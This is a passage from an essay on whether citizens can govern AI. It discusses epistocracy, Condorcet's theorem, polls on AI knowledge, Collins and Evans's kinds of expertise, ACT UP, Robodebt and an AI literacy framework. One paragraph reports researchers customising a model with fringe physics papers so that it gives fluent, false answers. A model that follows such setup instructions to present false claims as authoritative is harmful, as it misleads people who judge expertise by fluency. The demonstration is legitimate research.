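His alternative is epistocracy, or rule by those who know. A state might allow only people who pass an exam to vote, or give educated people extra votes, as John Stuart Mill proposed. In a subtler version, everyone votes and takes a short test of political knowledge. Statisticians then estimate how an electorate with the same mix of incomes, races and sexes would have voted if everyone had scored full marks, and that estimate decides the election.

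The philosopher David Estlund objects that knowing better doesn't by itself give anyone authority over other people. A patient may ignore even an excellent doctor. Brennan can reply that voters, unlike patients, impose their choices on everyone else. Estlund also warns that an educated electorate might share biases that nobody has identified. Delli Carpini's findings make this a practical worry, because levels of political knowledge differ by race, gender and class. Brennan's statistical version tries to correct for such differences, but can do so only for traits that somebody has measured.

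Another problem with a voter exam is that the officials who write it would have a stake in who passes. Until the 1960s, Southern states used literacy tests to stop Black Americans from voting. Brennan argues correctly that past abuse doesn't rule out a fair test, but the conflict of interest would remain.

The difficulty is worse for AI, because many of the people who would score highest on an exam about advanced AI work for its developers, and the models would outscore most of them. If test scores were enough to confer political power, there would be a strong case for giving it to the models. Brennan could fairly answer that competent rule also requires good faith, and that no exam can establish that a model or a developer's employees have it.

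### Condorcet: many voters, and the errors they share

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed how voters who are individually unreliable may still decide well together. Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong answer, and three voters each independently have a 55% chance of choosing the right one. All three are right in 0.55³, or 16.6%, of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or 40.8%. The majority is therefore right 57.5% of the time, slightly more often than any one voter.

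For any odd number of voters n, the chance of a correct majority is

Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick the k voters who are right.

| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
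| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The theorem supports democracy's critics as much as its defenders, since if each voter is slightly worse than chance, the majority in a large electorate will almost always be wrong. It also doesn't apply to questions without a right answer, such as how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose press coverage is sound in half of all elections and misleading in the other half, and each of 101 voters is right 70% of the time after sound coverage and 40% of the time after misleading coverage. The average voter is then right 55% of the time. The majority is almost always right after sound coverage but right only about 2% of the time after misleading coverage, so overall it is right about 51% of the time. The majority therefore does worse than the average voter, and adding more voters makes it slightly less accurate.

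Chatbots could become a shared source of error of this kind, especially because different models may make the same mistakes. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling organisation. In the poll, 21% of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue in the midterms, so most adults still relied on other sources.

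### A shortcut that worked in California

In November 1988, Californians voted on five competing measures to reform car insurance. The measures were long and technical, and the insurers, trial lawyers and consumer groups behind them spent more than $80 million on the campaign. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 voters as they left polling places in Los Angeles County. He asked how they had voted, tested what they knew about the measures, and checked whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each one.

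Lupia reported in 1994 that voters who knew little about the measures' contents but knew the industry's position voted much like the best-informed voters. Voters who lacked both kinds of knowledge voted differently. In Downs's terms, the shortcut reduced C from several evenings to a few minutes without much loss in the quality of the vote. The study can't prove that knowing the industry's position caused the difference, since people who knew it may have differed from the others in ways the survey didn't measure. It also uses informed voters as its standard, and they can be wrong. But it shows that failing a quiz on the details of a measure doesn't mean that someone will vote badly on it.

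Voters have no equally good shortcut for AI regulation. Insurers' interests were fairly uniform and easy to guess, so drivers could infer something about a measure from insurers' support for it. AI companies are divided over regulation, as Greg Brockman's campaign money and Anthropic's draft bill show. A large developer may even favour a rule because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. A company's position is more informative when it goes against the company's interests, as when a developer supports a rule that would delay its own next model. But a voter has to know something about the business to recognise this.

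Party labels are no more reliable. The SAFE AI Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill each have sponsors from both parties. Voters do follow their parties on AI, but this doesn't always lead them to support different policies. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports surveys from late 2024 and August 2026, before and after the White House changed hands. The share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Yet 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

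This could change if the parties took clearer positions. Delli Carpini notes that in 1956 and 1960, when the parties differed little on federal aid to minorities, only about 20% of people saw the Democrats as the more liberal party on the issue. In 1964 and 1968, after the parties had moved apart, 50 to 60% did.

When judging a bill, voters might do better to look at endorsements from groups whose interests they share, such as a union or a consumer organisation, provided the group has studied the bill. Endorsements help with an existing bill, but they won't help people notice that an employer is using AI or put a neglected problem on the agenda.

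### What people know about AI

Some surveys test people's knowledge of AI, while others ask how much they think they know. The results are quite different.

*How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reanalysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. While 86% knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, only 39% knew that AI systems learn to write from huge amounts of text. When asked what a chatbot does with a question, 28% correctly said that it guesses which words should come next, while 45% thought that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Condorcet's theorem does not apply when people share an error like this one, and a vote on the question would have picked the wrong answer. The mistake is understandable, though, since many chatbots do search the web before they reply.

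Mishra may be right to fear that people who think chatbots look up answers in a database will trust them too much, but people can be wary of a machine without knowing how it works. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Only 51% of those in Mishra's data could say what "hallucination" means in AI, so a teacher who tested only that word would underestimate how many students knew that AI makes mistakes.

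The same caution applies to a YouGov (2026) poll that asked 1,000 Americans what "LLM" stands for (large language model). Rutgers researchers gave 5,154 adults a broader test between July and August 2026, asking them to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Their sample came from an online panel that people choose to join, so the results may not match the whole population.

| Test | All adults | Frequent users of AI |
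|---|---|---|
| How a chatbot produces an answer (Mishra) | 28% correct | 27% correct |
| What "LLM" stands for (YouGov) | 34% correct | 41% correct |
| Average score on 12 statements (Rutgers) | 48% | 49% |

Using AI often seems to teach people little about it, but it makes them feel knowledgeable. In the Rutgers survey, 59% of all adults and 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works. In February 2026, 48% of adults said they had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, according to Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026). When Pew asked which technology first came to mind, the most common answer was chatbots. People who think of AI as chatbots may not notice when a benefits office uses it.

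### What people want

Americans' opinions on AI are much more consistent than their test scores. Labow reports that 64% of respondents in the AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and only 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of the 5,119 adults Pew had surveyed in February said AI was developing too quickly, even though another 16% chose "not sure".

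Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, up slightly from 50% a year earlier. Only 9% were more excited than concerned. A survey of 2,002 British adults for *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) asked about the two feelings separately. It found that 77% were enthusiastic about the potential benefits of language models and 70% were concerned about the risks, so many people must have been both.

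People are surer that they want AI regulated than they are about who should regulate it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% of adults said in June and July that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 1% were unsure. In an earlier wave, 33% were unsure whether federal or state government should take the lead. Most respondents took part in both waves, and their answers about AI's effect on the country were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.64. These look like real opinions, if loosely held, but some can change quickly. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% in four months.

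Many of those who want regulation also doubt that the government can provide it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap between AI insiders* (2026), Americans trusted their government on this question less than people in any other country surveyed. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either one.

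Very few people take these views to the officials who write the rules. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines public consultations on AI in three countries. Australia received 510 comments and Colombia 73. The United States received 326 on how to treat models with downloadable weights, about one for every million residents. Aaronson and Moreno blame governments for publicising the consultations poorly. Downs's formula suggests another reason, because Aaronson and Moreno also found little sign that officials had responded to the comments. If officials ignore comments, p is close to zero for a commenter, as it is for a voter, even though the commenter is one of 326 and the voter one of 150 million.

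## Choosing the kind of expertise to aim for

An official has more reason to read a public comment if its writer knows something the official doesn't. A clerk who has watched a system misread the same form forty times knows something useful to the agency that bought it, even if the clerk knows nothing about neural networks. Anyone planning to educate the public about AI therefore has to decide what kind of knowledge to aim for, as well as how much. The most useful classification of expertise comes from Harry Collins and Robert Evans, two sociologists at Cardiff University.

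### Four kinds of knowledge

By 2002, sociologists had been showing for thirty years that scientists settle disputes partly through trust, habit and politics, and that people without certificates sometimes know things that certified experts don't. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) agreed, but complained that their colleagues could no longer say how far to widen the category of expert. They proposed treating expertise as something real that people acquire through experience and by spending time with those who have it, with or without a certificate.

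Most people have only a popular understanding of most sciences, drawn from the news, documentaries and popular books. These sources give the conclusions without the arguments that produced them, so outsiders often feel surer of a result than specialists, who keep hearing one another's objections. Reading the technical journals helps less than one might expect. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in spacetime, to bursts of gamma rays. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) recalls asking specialists about the paper and finding that nobody else had read it, because Weber had lost all credibility with them. To an outsider, it looked like a candidate for a Nobel Prize. People who read AI papers at home have the same difficulty telling which ones the field ignores.

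Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work, such as training or evaluating a model. Interactional expertise is enough fluency in the field's language to discuss and question the work without being able to do it. Collins and Evans also recognise experience-based expertise, the uncertified knowledge people gain by living or working with a problem. Others call this lay expertise, but Collins and Evans consider that term a contradiction because the people who have this knowledge are experts who belong to small groups with unusual experience.

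Experience alone doesn't produce expertise. Collins and Evans point out that someone may have spent many mornings lying in bed without becoming an expert at it. Daily use of a chatbot may likewise produce less expertise than users think, since frequent users in Mishra's survey were no better than other people at saying how a chatbot produces an answer.

Interactional expertise is the least familiar of the four, and an argument from 2000, printed in *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015), shows what it can do. Barry Barish directed LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves with laser instruments four kilometres long. He told Collins that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced unwanted noise to the level LIGO needed, so the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had recycled its laser light, as the full-size instruments would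 have to, and it hadn't. He then asked whether recycling might introduce noise, and Barish replied, "Of course", though he expected only a dull engineering problem. Collins couldn't have built this equipment, but he knew what to ask. When a developer says that its model passed a safety test, a citizen with similar fluency would ask whether the tested version had the same tools and safeguards as the one on sale.

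### The imitation game

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with a version of the parlour game that inspired Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) describes how the game worked in an experiment on blindness. A judge exchanges text messages with two hidden people. One belongs to the same group as the judge, and the other pretends to. The judge usually asks six to eight questions and then says which is which. When a sighted person pretends to be blind, the judge and the other player are blind. Then the researchers reverse the roles.

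They summarise many games with the identification ratio:

(right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all judgements, including "don't know"

A ratio of 1 means judges always catch the pretender, and 0 means they do no better than chance. If 20 judges make 12 right guesses and 4 wrong ones, and 4 can't decide, the ratio is (12 − 4) ÷ 20, or 0.4.

Colour-blind people grow up among people who talk about red and green, and, according to Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), judges could not tell them from people with normal colour vision by talking to them about colour. People with normal vision seldom hear colour-blind people discuss what they see, and they did worse when they pretended to be colour-blind. Judges with perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it, could pick out people who only pretended to have it. People without perfect pitch have rarely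 spent much time listening to those who have it. The contrast suggests that pretenders succeed because of the conversations they have been part of. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, reports the same pattern for blindness, with blind people doing better at passing as sighted than sighted people did at passing as blind, by 86% to 13%.

These experiments were small. Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016) describes plans for many more games to learn how large a sample would give a stable ratio. But Arsal and colleagues, who gave every player the same question about crossing a street, also found evidence that people can acquire this kind of knowledge by immersing themselves in a group.

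Collins took the test himself as a pretend physicist. He and a real gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven technical questions, and nine other specialists read both sets of answers. Seven couldn't tell which were Collins's, and two picked Collins as the physicist. That makes the identification ratio (0 − 2) ÷ 9, or about −0.22. The organisers had banned mathematical questions, nobody asked personal ones, and the researchers edited out stylistic giveaways. Even so, Collins had needed nearly a decade of immersion to do this well. He also reports that the physicist Alan Sokal was struck by his grasp of physics but thought that more ambitious research on science would require more.

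In 2015, after several years of less contact with the field, Collins tried again with eight new questions. This time, markers scored each answer from 1 to 4 without knowing who had written it, so the maximum total was 32.

| Who answered | Average score from gravitational-wave physicists | Average score from social scientists new to the field |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
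| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists in the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

With so few people involved, differences of a point or two mean little, but two of the larger patterns matter for AI. Physicists from outside the specialism did little better than social scientists, so a Nobel laureate in chemistry or a programmer who has never trained a model may have no special authority on what advanced AI will do. And markers who didn't know the subject could barely tell the groups apart.

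Collins also found that his knowledge had gone stale. On one question he was sure the physicists were wrong, but his own answer was ten years out of date. AI changes much faster than gravitational-wave detectors do, so a reporter or official who leaves the field for even a year or two should expect to make similar mistakes.

### Activists who changed the trials

*Impure Science* (1996), by the sociologist Steven Epstein, tells the best-known story of outsiders who acquired this fluency. ACT UP, a protest group founded in New York in 1987, wanted faster access to AIDS drugs. To test AZT, the first approved treatment, researchers had given some dying patients a placebo. Later trials often barred participants from taking other medicines, even those that might prevent a fatal pneumonia. Some patients had their capsules analysed and dropped out if they were on the placebo, and others pooled their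 pills so that everyone got at least some of the drug.

A few members, most with no scientific training, set out to learn how trials worked. Mark Harrington, later a leading activist, began by listing the words he didn't understand, and his list grew into a glossary for the group. Iris Long, a chemist who had worked on drug development, taught members how companies and regulators tested medicines. They read trial protocols, went to conferences and questioned sympathetic doctors until they could argue with researchers in the researchers' own terms.

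The activists made a scientific argument as well as a moral one. They said that if the rules were so harsh that patients secretly broke them, the results would be unreliable. They argued that admitting a wider range of patients and letting them take other medicines would make a trial fairer, and that doctors would learn more from it about the people they actually treated. Some statisticians already agreed. Susan Ellenberg, who worked on the government's AIDS trials, read the group's research agenda in 1989 and found much to agree with, and the statisticians began inviting activists to their meetings. That June, Anthony Fauci, who headed the government institute responsible for the trials, backed a "parallel track" that would give experimental drugs to patients who couldn't join a trial. By 1990, activists had seats on the committees that planned the research.

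The learning took about three years from ACT UP's founding and was very hard work for the few who did it. They also had unusual access. Many were well educated and knew doctors socially, and protests outside government buildings gave officials a reason to invite them in. Most groups that AI affects have neither advantage.

Fluency also caused problems. The experts within the movement grew apart from members who hadn't learned the language, and in 1992 several of them left to form a separate organisation. Activists had also urged regulators to judge drugs by their effect on immune-cell counts, which would be quicker than waiting to see who survived. In 1993 a large European trial found that early AZT improved the counts without prolonging lives. Some activists, who by then knew enough to see why the evidence had changed, called for longer trials.

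### Farmers whom nobody asked

In the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, officials didn't use the experts they needed, who were nearby. Rain in early May 1986 brought down radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl reactor. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there for only three weeks, because its scientists expected the contamination to fall quickly. They were relying on studies of clay soils, which bind caesium. But the hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile and returns to the grass. The government had to extend the ban indefinitely and lifted the last restrictions only in 2012.

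Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University, interviewed the farmers. They told him officials had suggested feeding the sheep straw, which the farmers said no hill sheep would eat. Scientists spread the mineral bentonite on fenced plots and kept sheep there to see whether it would reduce contamination. Farmers warned that animals used to the open fell would lose condition in pens, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment for that reason. Officials also proposed keeping the sheep longer in the valleys, where the grass was cleaner, but the farmers knew this would use up the grass they needed for the rest of the year.

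The farmers had learned all this over a lifetime, often from their parents, but they lacked access to the people making decisions. Collins and Evans classify their knowledge as contributory, because it could have improved the scientific work directly. The farmers didn't need to speak the scientists' language, as long as the scientists had enough interactional expertise in sheep farming to understand them. Collins and Evans suggest that otherwise someone who could speak to both sides, such as a Greenpeace scientist, might have represented the farmers. AIDS activists solved the same problem by learning to speak the scientists' language themselves.

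The farmers' expertise had limits. They knew how sheep graze, but they could not see or smell caesium, so they could not tell how contaminated the sheep were. Many suspected that the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant, which had a serious fire in 1957, had contaminated the fells long before Chernobyl. Officials at first blamed Chernobyl alone. Scientists later attributed about half the caesium to older sources, including the fire and weapons tests. The farmers' suspicion was partly right, but they could not have confirmed it without laboratory work.

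### Who frames the question

Wynne didn't accept this use of his research. He and Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics at Harvard, both published replies in 2003. In *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, Jasanoff argued that the public needs to challenge how experts frame a question, as well as contribute useful knowledge. Wynne similarly objected that the ministry in Cumbria focused on when caesium levels would fall, while the farmers also wanted to know how their farms would survive and whether the authorities had misled them about Sellafield for thirty years. An adviser who brought the farmers' knowledge of grazing into the ministry's experiments would have left those questions unanswered.

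Collins and Evans replied that they had never wanted experts to decide what matters. They said that every citizen has a political right to help choose the question, but that once a society has chosen it, some people are better placed than others to answer the technical part. They have since described their theory as a defence against both excessive reliance on science and unrestrained suspicion of experts.

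Their reply is reasonable, but it assumes that someone consults the public before the technical work begins. With advanced AI, developers have usually chosen the tests before anyone outside has heard of the model. A system card may devote fifty pages to whether a model could help build a weapon and none to how it will affect junior office jobs. A student who can discuss those fifty pages fluently could easily miss the omission. Students therefore need practice in asking what a report should have covered, which requires no technical expertise.

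### Two benefit systems and the people who found the faults

Governments have already made mistakes like those in Cumbria when using automated systems. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare payments with tax records. The records often showed only a year's total income, so the system divided it evenly between 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, a total of A$26,000, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The system would calculate her income as A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, and the government would demand money back. People then had to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before.

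People who received these demands could see the mistake by checking them against their own records. At the end of 2016, volunteers set up a website, Not My Debt, to collect recipients' stories, which showed that the errors followed a pattern. Legal aid lawyers took up individual cases, and in November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt it had calculated in this way was invalid. By then it had raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

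Officials had been warned about the problem. A royal commission found in 2023 that the government had received legal advice in 2014 that the method was probably unlawful. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, also ruled against the method, but the tribunal didn't publish such decisions and the department didn't appeal, so other people with debts never heard about the ruling. Better-informed officials would not have been enough, because the people affected also needed a way to find one another.

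In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a model to flag childcare benefit applications that seemed likely to contain errors or fraud. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff who checked the flagged applications didn't learn why the model had flagged them. The authority also interpreted the law so strictly that a small error could force a family to repay a whole year's benefit, and tens of thousands of families fell into debt or worse.

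Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, noticed in 2014 that many families who used the same childcare agency had lost their payments at the same time, and she fought the authority for their files. Reporters and two members of parliament pursued the affair until the government resigned in January 2021. But families could not have learned from their letters that the model used citizenship as a factor. Investigating that required the data protection regulator, which could demand internal documents.

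Both of these systems were far simpler than advanced AI. Anyone with payslips and a calculator could show what Robodebt had done wrong, and much of the harm in the Dutch case came from the law and how officials applied it. An advanced model that assesses benefit claims might give each family a different, well-written reason for refusal. The families would still know when the facts about them were wrong, but they would find it much harder to see that their cases had anything in common. The model might also contain no rule that anyone could read to find the fault. People with experience-based expertise will still notice that something has gone wrong, but finding the cause will more often require people with contributory expertise and access to the model.

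### When fluency is cheap

Until recently, anyone who could discuss a specialist field fluently had probably spent years with specialists. Because of language models, fluency no longer implies that experience. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) points out that citizens often take fluency as a sign of expertise because they have few other signs to go by.

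To show the danger, they customised versions of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, an online archive of unorthodox physics, and told it to treat the papers as authoritative without comparing them to mainstream work. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and nobody had to retrain the model. Two physicists then marked the answers out of ten. On the fine-structure constant, a number important in atomic physics, the ordinary model scored between 6 and 10, while the altered one scored zero or close to it. The altered model claimed, for example, that the constant could be derived from the best way to pack spheres.

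Collins and colleagues thought these answers would convince non-specialists, but did not test this. Collins's 2015 retest makes this plausible, since markers new to the field gave everyone much the same score. Collins and colleagues' broader claim, that models fall short of human experts because they have never been part of a scientific community, is less persuasive now that models do research-level mathematics. But the demonstration worked because the model followed the instructions of whoever set it up, and a stronger model could make the same false case more skilfully.

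A written imitation game can therefore no longer show that a person has interactional expertise, since someone without it could pass using a phone. A teacher can still run the game face to face, without devices. The argument with Barish also suggests a better test than any quiz, which is to show students what a developer says and have them write the next question. Officials who read public comments have a similar problem. A polished technical submission used to be some evidence that its author knew the subject, but now officials should give more weight to dates, documents and particular cases. This could even help people like the Cumbrian farmers, who knew plenty of specifics but lacked polish. A model can also put their knowledge into technical language in minutes, though they would still need someone to help with the follow-up questions.

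### Who needs which kind

Different people need different kinds of expertise. No country could give every voter ten years' experience among AI researchers, and it would gain little by trying.

| Who | What to aim for | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | Popular understanding of how companies build, test and release models, and the ability to record and report a bad decision | School lessons, with updates in adult life |
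| Members of a citizens' assembly | Enough understanding of one question to examine witnesses | Several weekends, and an adviser who has interactional expertise and takes no money from developers |
| Specialist reporters | Interactional expertise | Years of regular contact with people who train and test models |
| Regulators and auditors | Contributory expertise among those who test models, and interactional expertise among those who manage them | Access to models inside companies, and time with the people whom the models affect |
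| Affected groups | The experience they already have, and an ally who can explain it to technical staff | Access to their own records, and support from a union or legal aid service |

Popular understanding is a modest goal for voters, but most don't have it yet. They also need to know that their own experience may count as evidence, and a school can teach them in an afternoon to keep any letter they received, note the date and find out whether the same thing has happened to anyone else.

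Planners are most likely to promise too much when the learners are assembly members. Members can't gain in a few weekends the fluency that took Collins nearly a decade to acquire and ACT UP's activists about three years. An adviser can supply that fluency, as Collins and Evans proposed for the farmers, while the members decide what matters and whether their questions have been answered directly. Because an adviser also influences what members hear, they should be able to choose their own and dismiss one they don't trust.

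Reporters and activists may both become fluent, but this doesn't put them in the same position. Evan Selinger and John Mix object in *On interactional expertise* that Collins treats activists, sociologists, critics and journalists as equals in knowledge. The objection is a useful warning here. A reporter who depends on a developer for interviews has a reason to go easy on it, and an auditor who used to work for the developer may share its assumptions about which tests matter. Neither problem would show up in an imitation game. (How citizens can judge such people is a separate skill.)

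Regulators need the widest range of expertise. Some of their staff must be able to design and run tests, or the agency will have to accept the developer's choice of tests. Managers need less. Collins and Evans say that people who run large scientific projects draw on "referred expertise", meaning they have done comparable technical work elsewhere and know what it involves. Even an agency full of excellent testers could repeat the ministry's mistake in Cumbria. If it oversees models that assess benefit claims, some of its staff should spend enough time with claimants and caseworkers to understand them when they explain what went wrong.

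## Choosing an AI literacy curriculum

Only schools could teach almost every future voter the basics of how companies build, test and release AI models. Most schools will base their lessons on parts of a published framework, which lists what students should know and be able to do. The framework with the most official backing comes from the European Commission and the OECD, which released it on 18 June 2026. It is a sound guide to using AI carefully, but a student could meet almost all of its goals without learning who is allowed to inspect a model.

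### From five big ideas to nineteen competences

The first widely used frameworks came from computer scientists. In 2018, American associations of AI researchers and computer science teachers started AI4K12, which organized the subject around five "big ideas". The first four are that computers perceive the world through sensors, build representations of it to reason with, learn from data, and need many kinds of knowledge to interact naturally with people. The fifth, and the only one about society, is that they can affect it for good or ill.

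*What Is AI Literacy?* (2020), by Duri Long and Brian Magerko of Georgia Tech, defines AI literacy as being able to evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool. The paper draws 17 competencies from existing research, starting with recognising when a device uses AI. One is ethics, but none deals with how a society makes rules for AI. UNESCO came closer to covering this in 2024, when it published one framework for teachers and another for students. One of the 12 student competencies is citizenship in the era of AI, though it is more about values and a sense of responsibility than about procedures.

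The OECD and European Commission's draft *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2025) builds on much of this work. Its technical content comes partly from AI4K12, and UNESCO's work prompted the two organizations to separate what students should achieve from what teachers can do to help.

The final version, the OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), has four domains: engaging with AI (recognising and questioning it), creating with it, managing it (dividing work between people and machines), and shaping it (examining and improving AI systems). Each of the 19 competences in these domains has a basic, an intermediate and an advanced level, with a sample lesson for each, 57 in all. The levels don't correspond to ages, because students start with very different experience of AI.

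The competence on energy and natural resources shows how the levels work. At the basic level, students list the classroom devices that need charging or cooling and learn that AI also runs on hardware and electricity. At the intermediate level, they produce an article, podcast or video comparing the energy used to train a large model with the energy a household uses. At the advanced level, they research how data centres affect different communities and identify policies that would encourage responsible development.

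### What changed after the draft

The May 2025 draft had 22 competences, and its fourth domain was called "Designing AI" instead of "Shape AI". By the end of October, more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries had commented on it. The German edition of the final framework, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), summarises their comments. Many thought the draft was too positive about AI. They asked for more scepticism, more about environmental harm, more reflection by students on their own habits, more chances for students to make decisions about AI, and levels that would show teachers what progress looks like.

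The drafters acted on most of this. In *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, the project's own account of the changes, Rowe (2026) reports that students now learn how to use AI and how to decide when not to. The lessons include offline activities. In one, a student plays a robot that sorts pictures of rubbish by fixed rules and fails when a new kind of item appears.

Law and government were not among the five main themes of the feedback. Teachers gave 41% of the survey responses, while young people and parents, whom schools' AI policies affect most, gave only 3% and 1%. The framework's limited civic content may therefore reflect what respondents asked for rather than a decision to keep politics out.

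Some civic content even became vaguer. The draft included a statement that AI plays a growing part in decisions about people, "from hiring practices to healthcare to criminal justice". The equivalent statement in the German edition lists filtering information, making recommendations, classifying things and recognising patterns. A student could use the first list to decide which institutions to ask about AI, but the second describes only what the software does.

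### Checking the competences against the tasks of oversight

The table sets each competence beside whichever of the five oversight tasks it helps with most.

| Competence | What students learn to do | Closest oversight task |
|---|---|---|
| Engage 1 | Recognise AI's role and influence | Noticing |
| Engage 2 | Describe how AI works without common misconceptions | Judging claims |
| Engage 3 | Decide whether to accept, revise or reject an output | Judging claims |
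| Engage 4 | Examine how recommendations inform or limit people's views | Noticing |
| Engage 5 | Compare how AI systems use energy and natural resources | Judging claims |
| Engage 6 | Explain how AI could amplify society's biases | Asking who controls it |
| Engage 7 | Analyse how well a use of AI fits ethical principles | Choosing policies |
| Create 1 | Use AI to explore approaches that build on their own ideas | None |
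| Create 2 | Make prototypes and combine ideas with different AI tools | None |
| Create 3 | Direct AI to give feedback and refine results | None |
| Create 4 | Analyse how AI can protect or violate authenticity and intellectual property | Choosing policies |
| Manage 1 | Decide whether a task calls for AI | None |
| Manage 2 | Choose a suitable kind of AI for a task | None |
| Manage 3 | Break up a problem and decide which parts AI should do | None |
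| Manage 4 | Monitor and evaluate AI throughout a project | Checking afterwards |
| Shape 1 | Investigate how a system should work, for whom, and its limits | Asking who controls it |
| Shape 2 | Evaluate a system with criteria, test cases and users' feedback | Judging claims |
| Shape 3 | Design a system with attention to its data | Judging claims |
| Shape 4 | Improve a system for people's well-being | None |

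Twelve of the 19 competences help with at least one task, although several are loose matches. Manage 4, for instance, covers monitoring AI in one's own project, which builds a useful habit but doesn't equip anyone to judge whether a regulator has done its job.

Far fewer competences *require* civic knowledge, in the sense that a student couldn't reach the advanced level without knowing something about a law, an institution or how a group makes decisions. Only Create 4 clearly does, because students need some idea of what copyright protects. Engage 6 arguably does too, because advanced students analyse how companies and institutions use AI to serve particular interests. The other 17 don't, and none of the 19 requires students to know who may inspect a model, how to appeal against an automated decision or how a legislature makes a rule.

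The framework does include a statement that people should understand, audit and regulate AI systems. Its authors attach it to just one competence, Shape 4, where students redesign AI tools. In the three sample lessons, they suggest clearer instructions for a classroom tool, plan changes to software that predicts demand for library books, and build a model that warns people with asthma about bad air. No auditor or regulator appears in any of them. Few of these students will go on to design AI systems, but nearly all of them will be able to vote. (Planners who use the framework's labels to search for civic lessons should also read the lessons themselves. Create 4, on copyright, has exactly the same labels as Create 2, on making prototypes, which looks like a copying error.)

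Some sample lessons come close to oversight, and a teacher could often get the rest of the way with one more question.

| Lesson | What students do | A question to add |
|---|---|---|
| Shape 1, basic | Read model cards, which describe a model's training data, intended uses and limits, and discuss appropriate uses | Who checked that the card is accurate? |
| Shape 1, advanced | Study how a navigation app saves some drivers time but may bring traffic and noise to certain neighbourhoods | Who could make the company change the routes? |
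| Engage 4, advanced | Read cases in which social media recommendations affected public understanding of an issue, and discuss the effect on voting | What may an election authority demand from the platform? |
| Engage 5, advanced | Identify policies for responsible AI and data centre development | Which body could adopt each policy, and when does it meet? |
| Engage 6, advanced | Explore how an institution's use of AI might benefit some groups and harm others | How could someone in the harmed group appeal? |
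| Create 4, advanced | Compare art made by people, by AI and by both, and discuss what copyright should protect | Who decides that now, and who wants to change it? |

### Whether the gap is a fault

Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, argue that the gap is serious. The two, who teach at the University of North Texas, compared four frameworks from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the OECD and Commission. They conclude that all four treat the AI-literate person as a careful consumer, who checks what AI produces but has no say in the systems that produce it. They would teach three things together: using AI for one's own purposes, questioning how it frames a subject, and "participatory governance". The last, which they call the most neglected part of AI literacy, includes knowing how the law treats AI, whose interests shape its development, and how to take part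 in public consultations.

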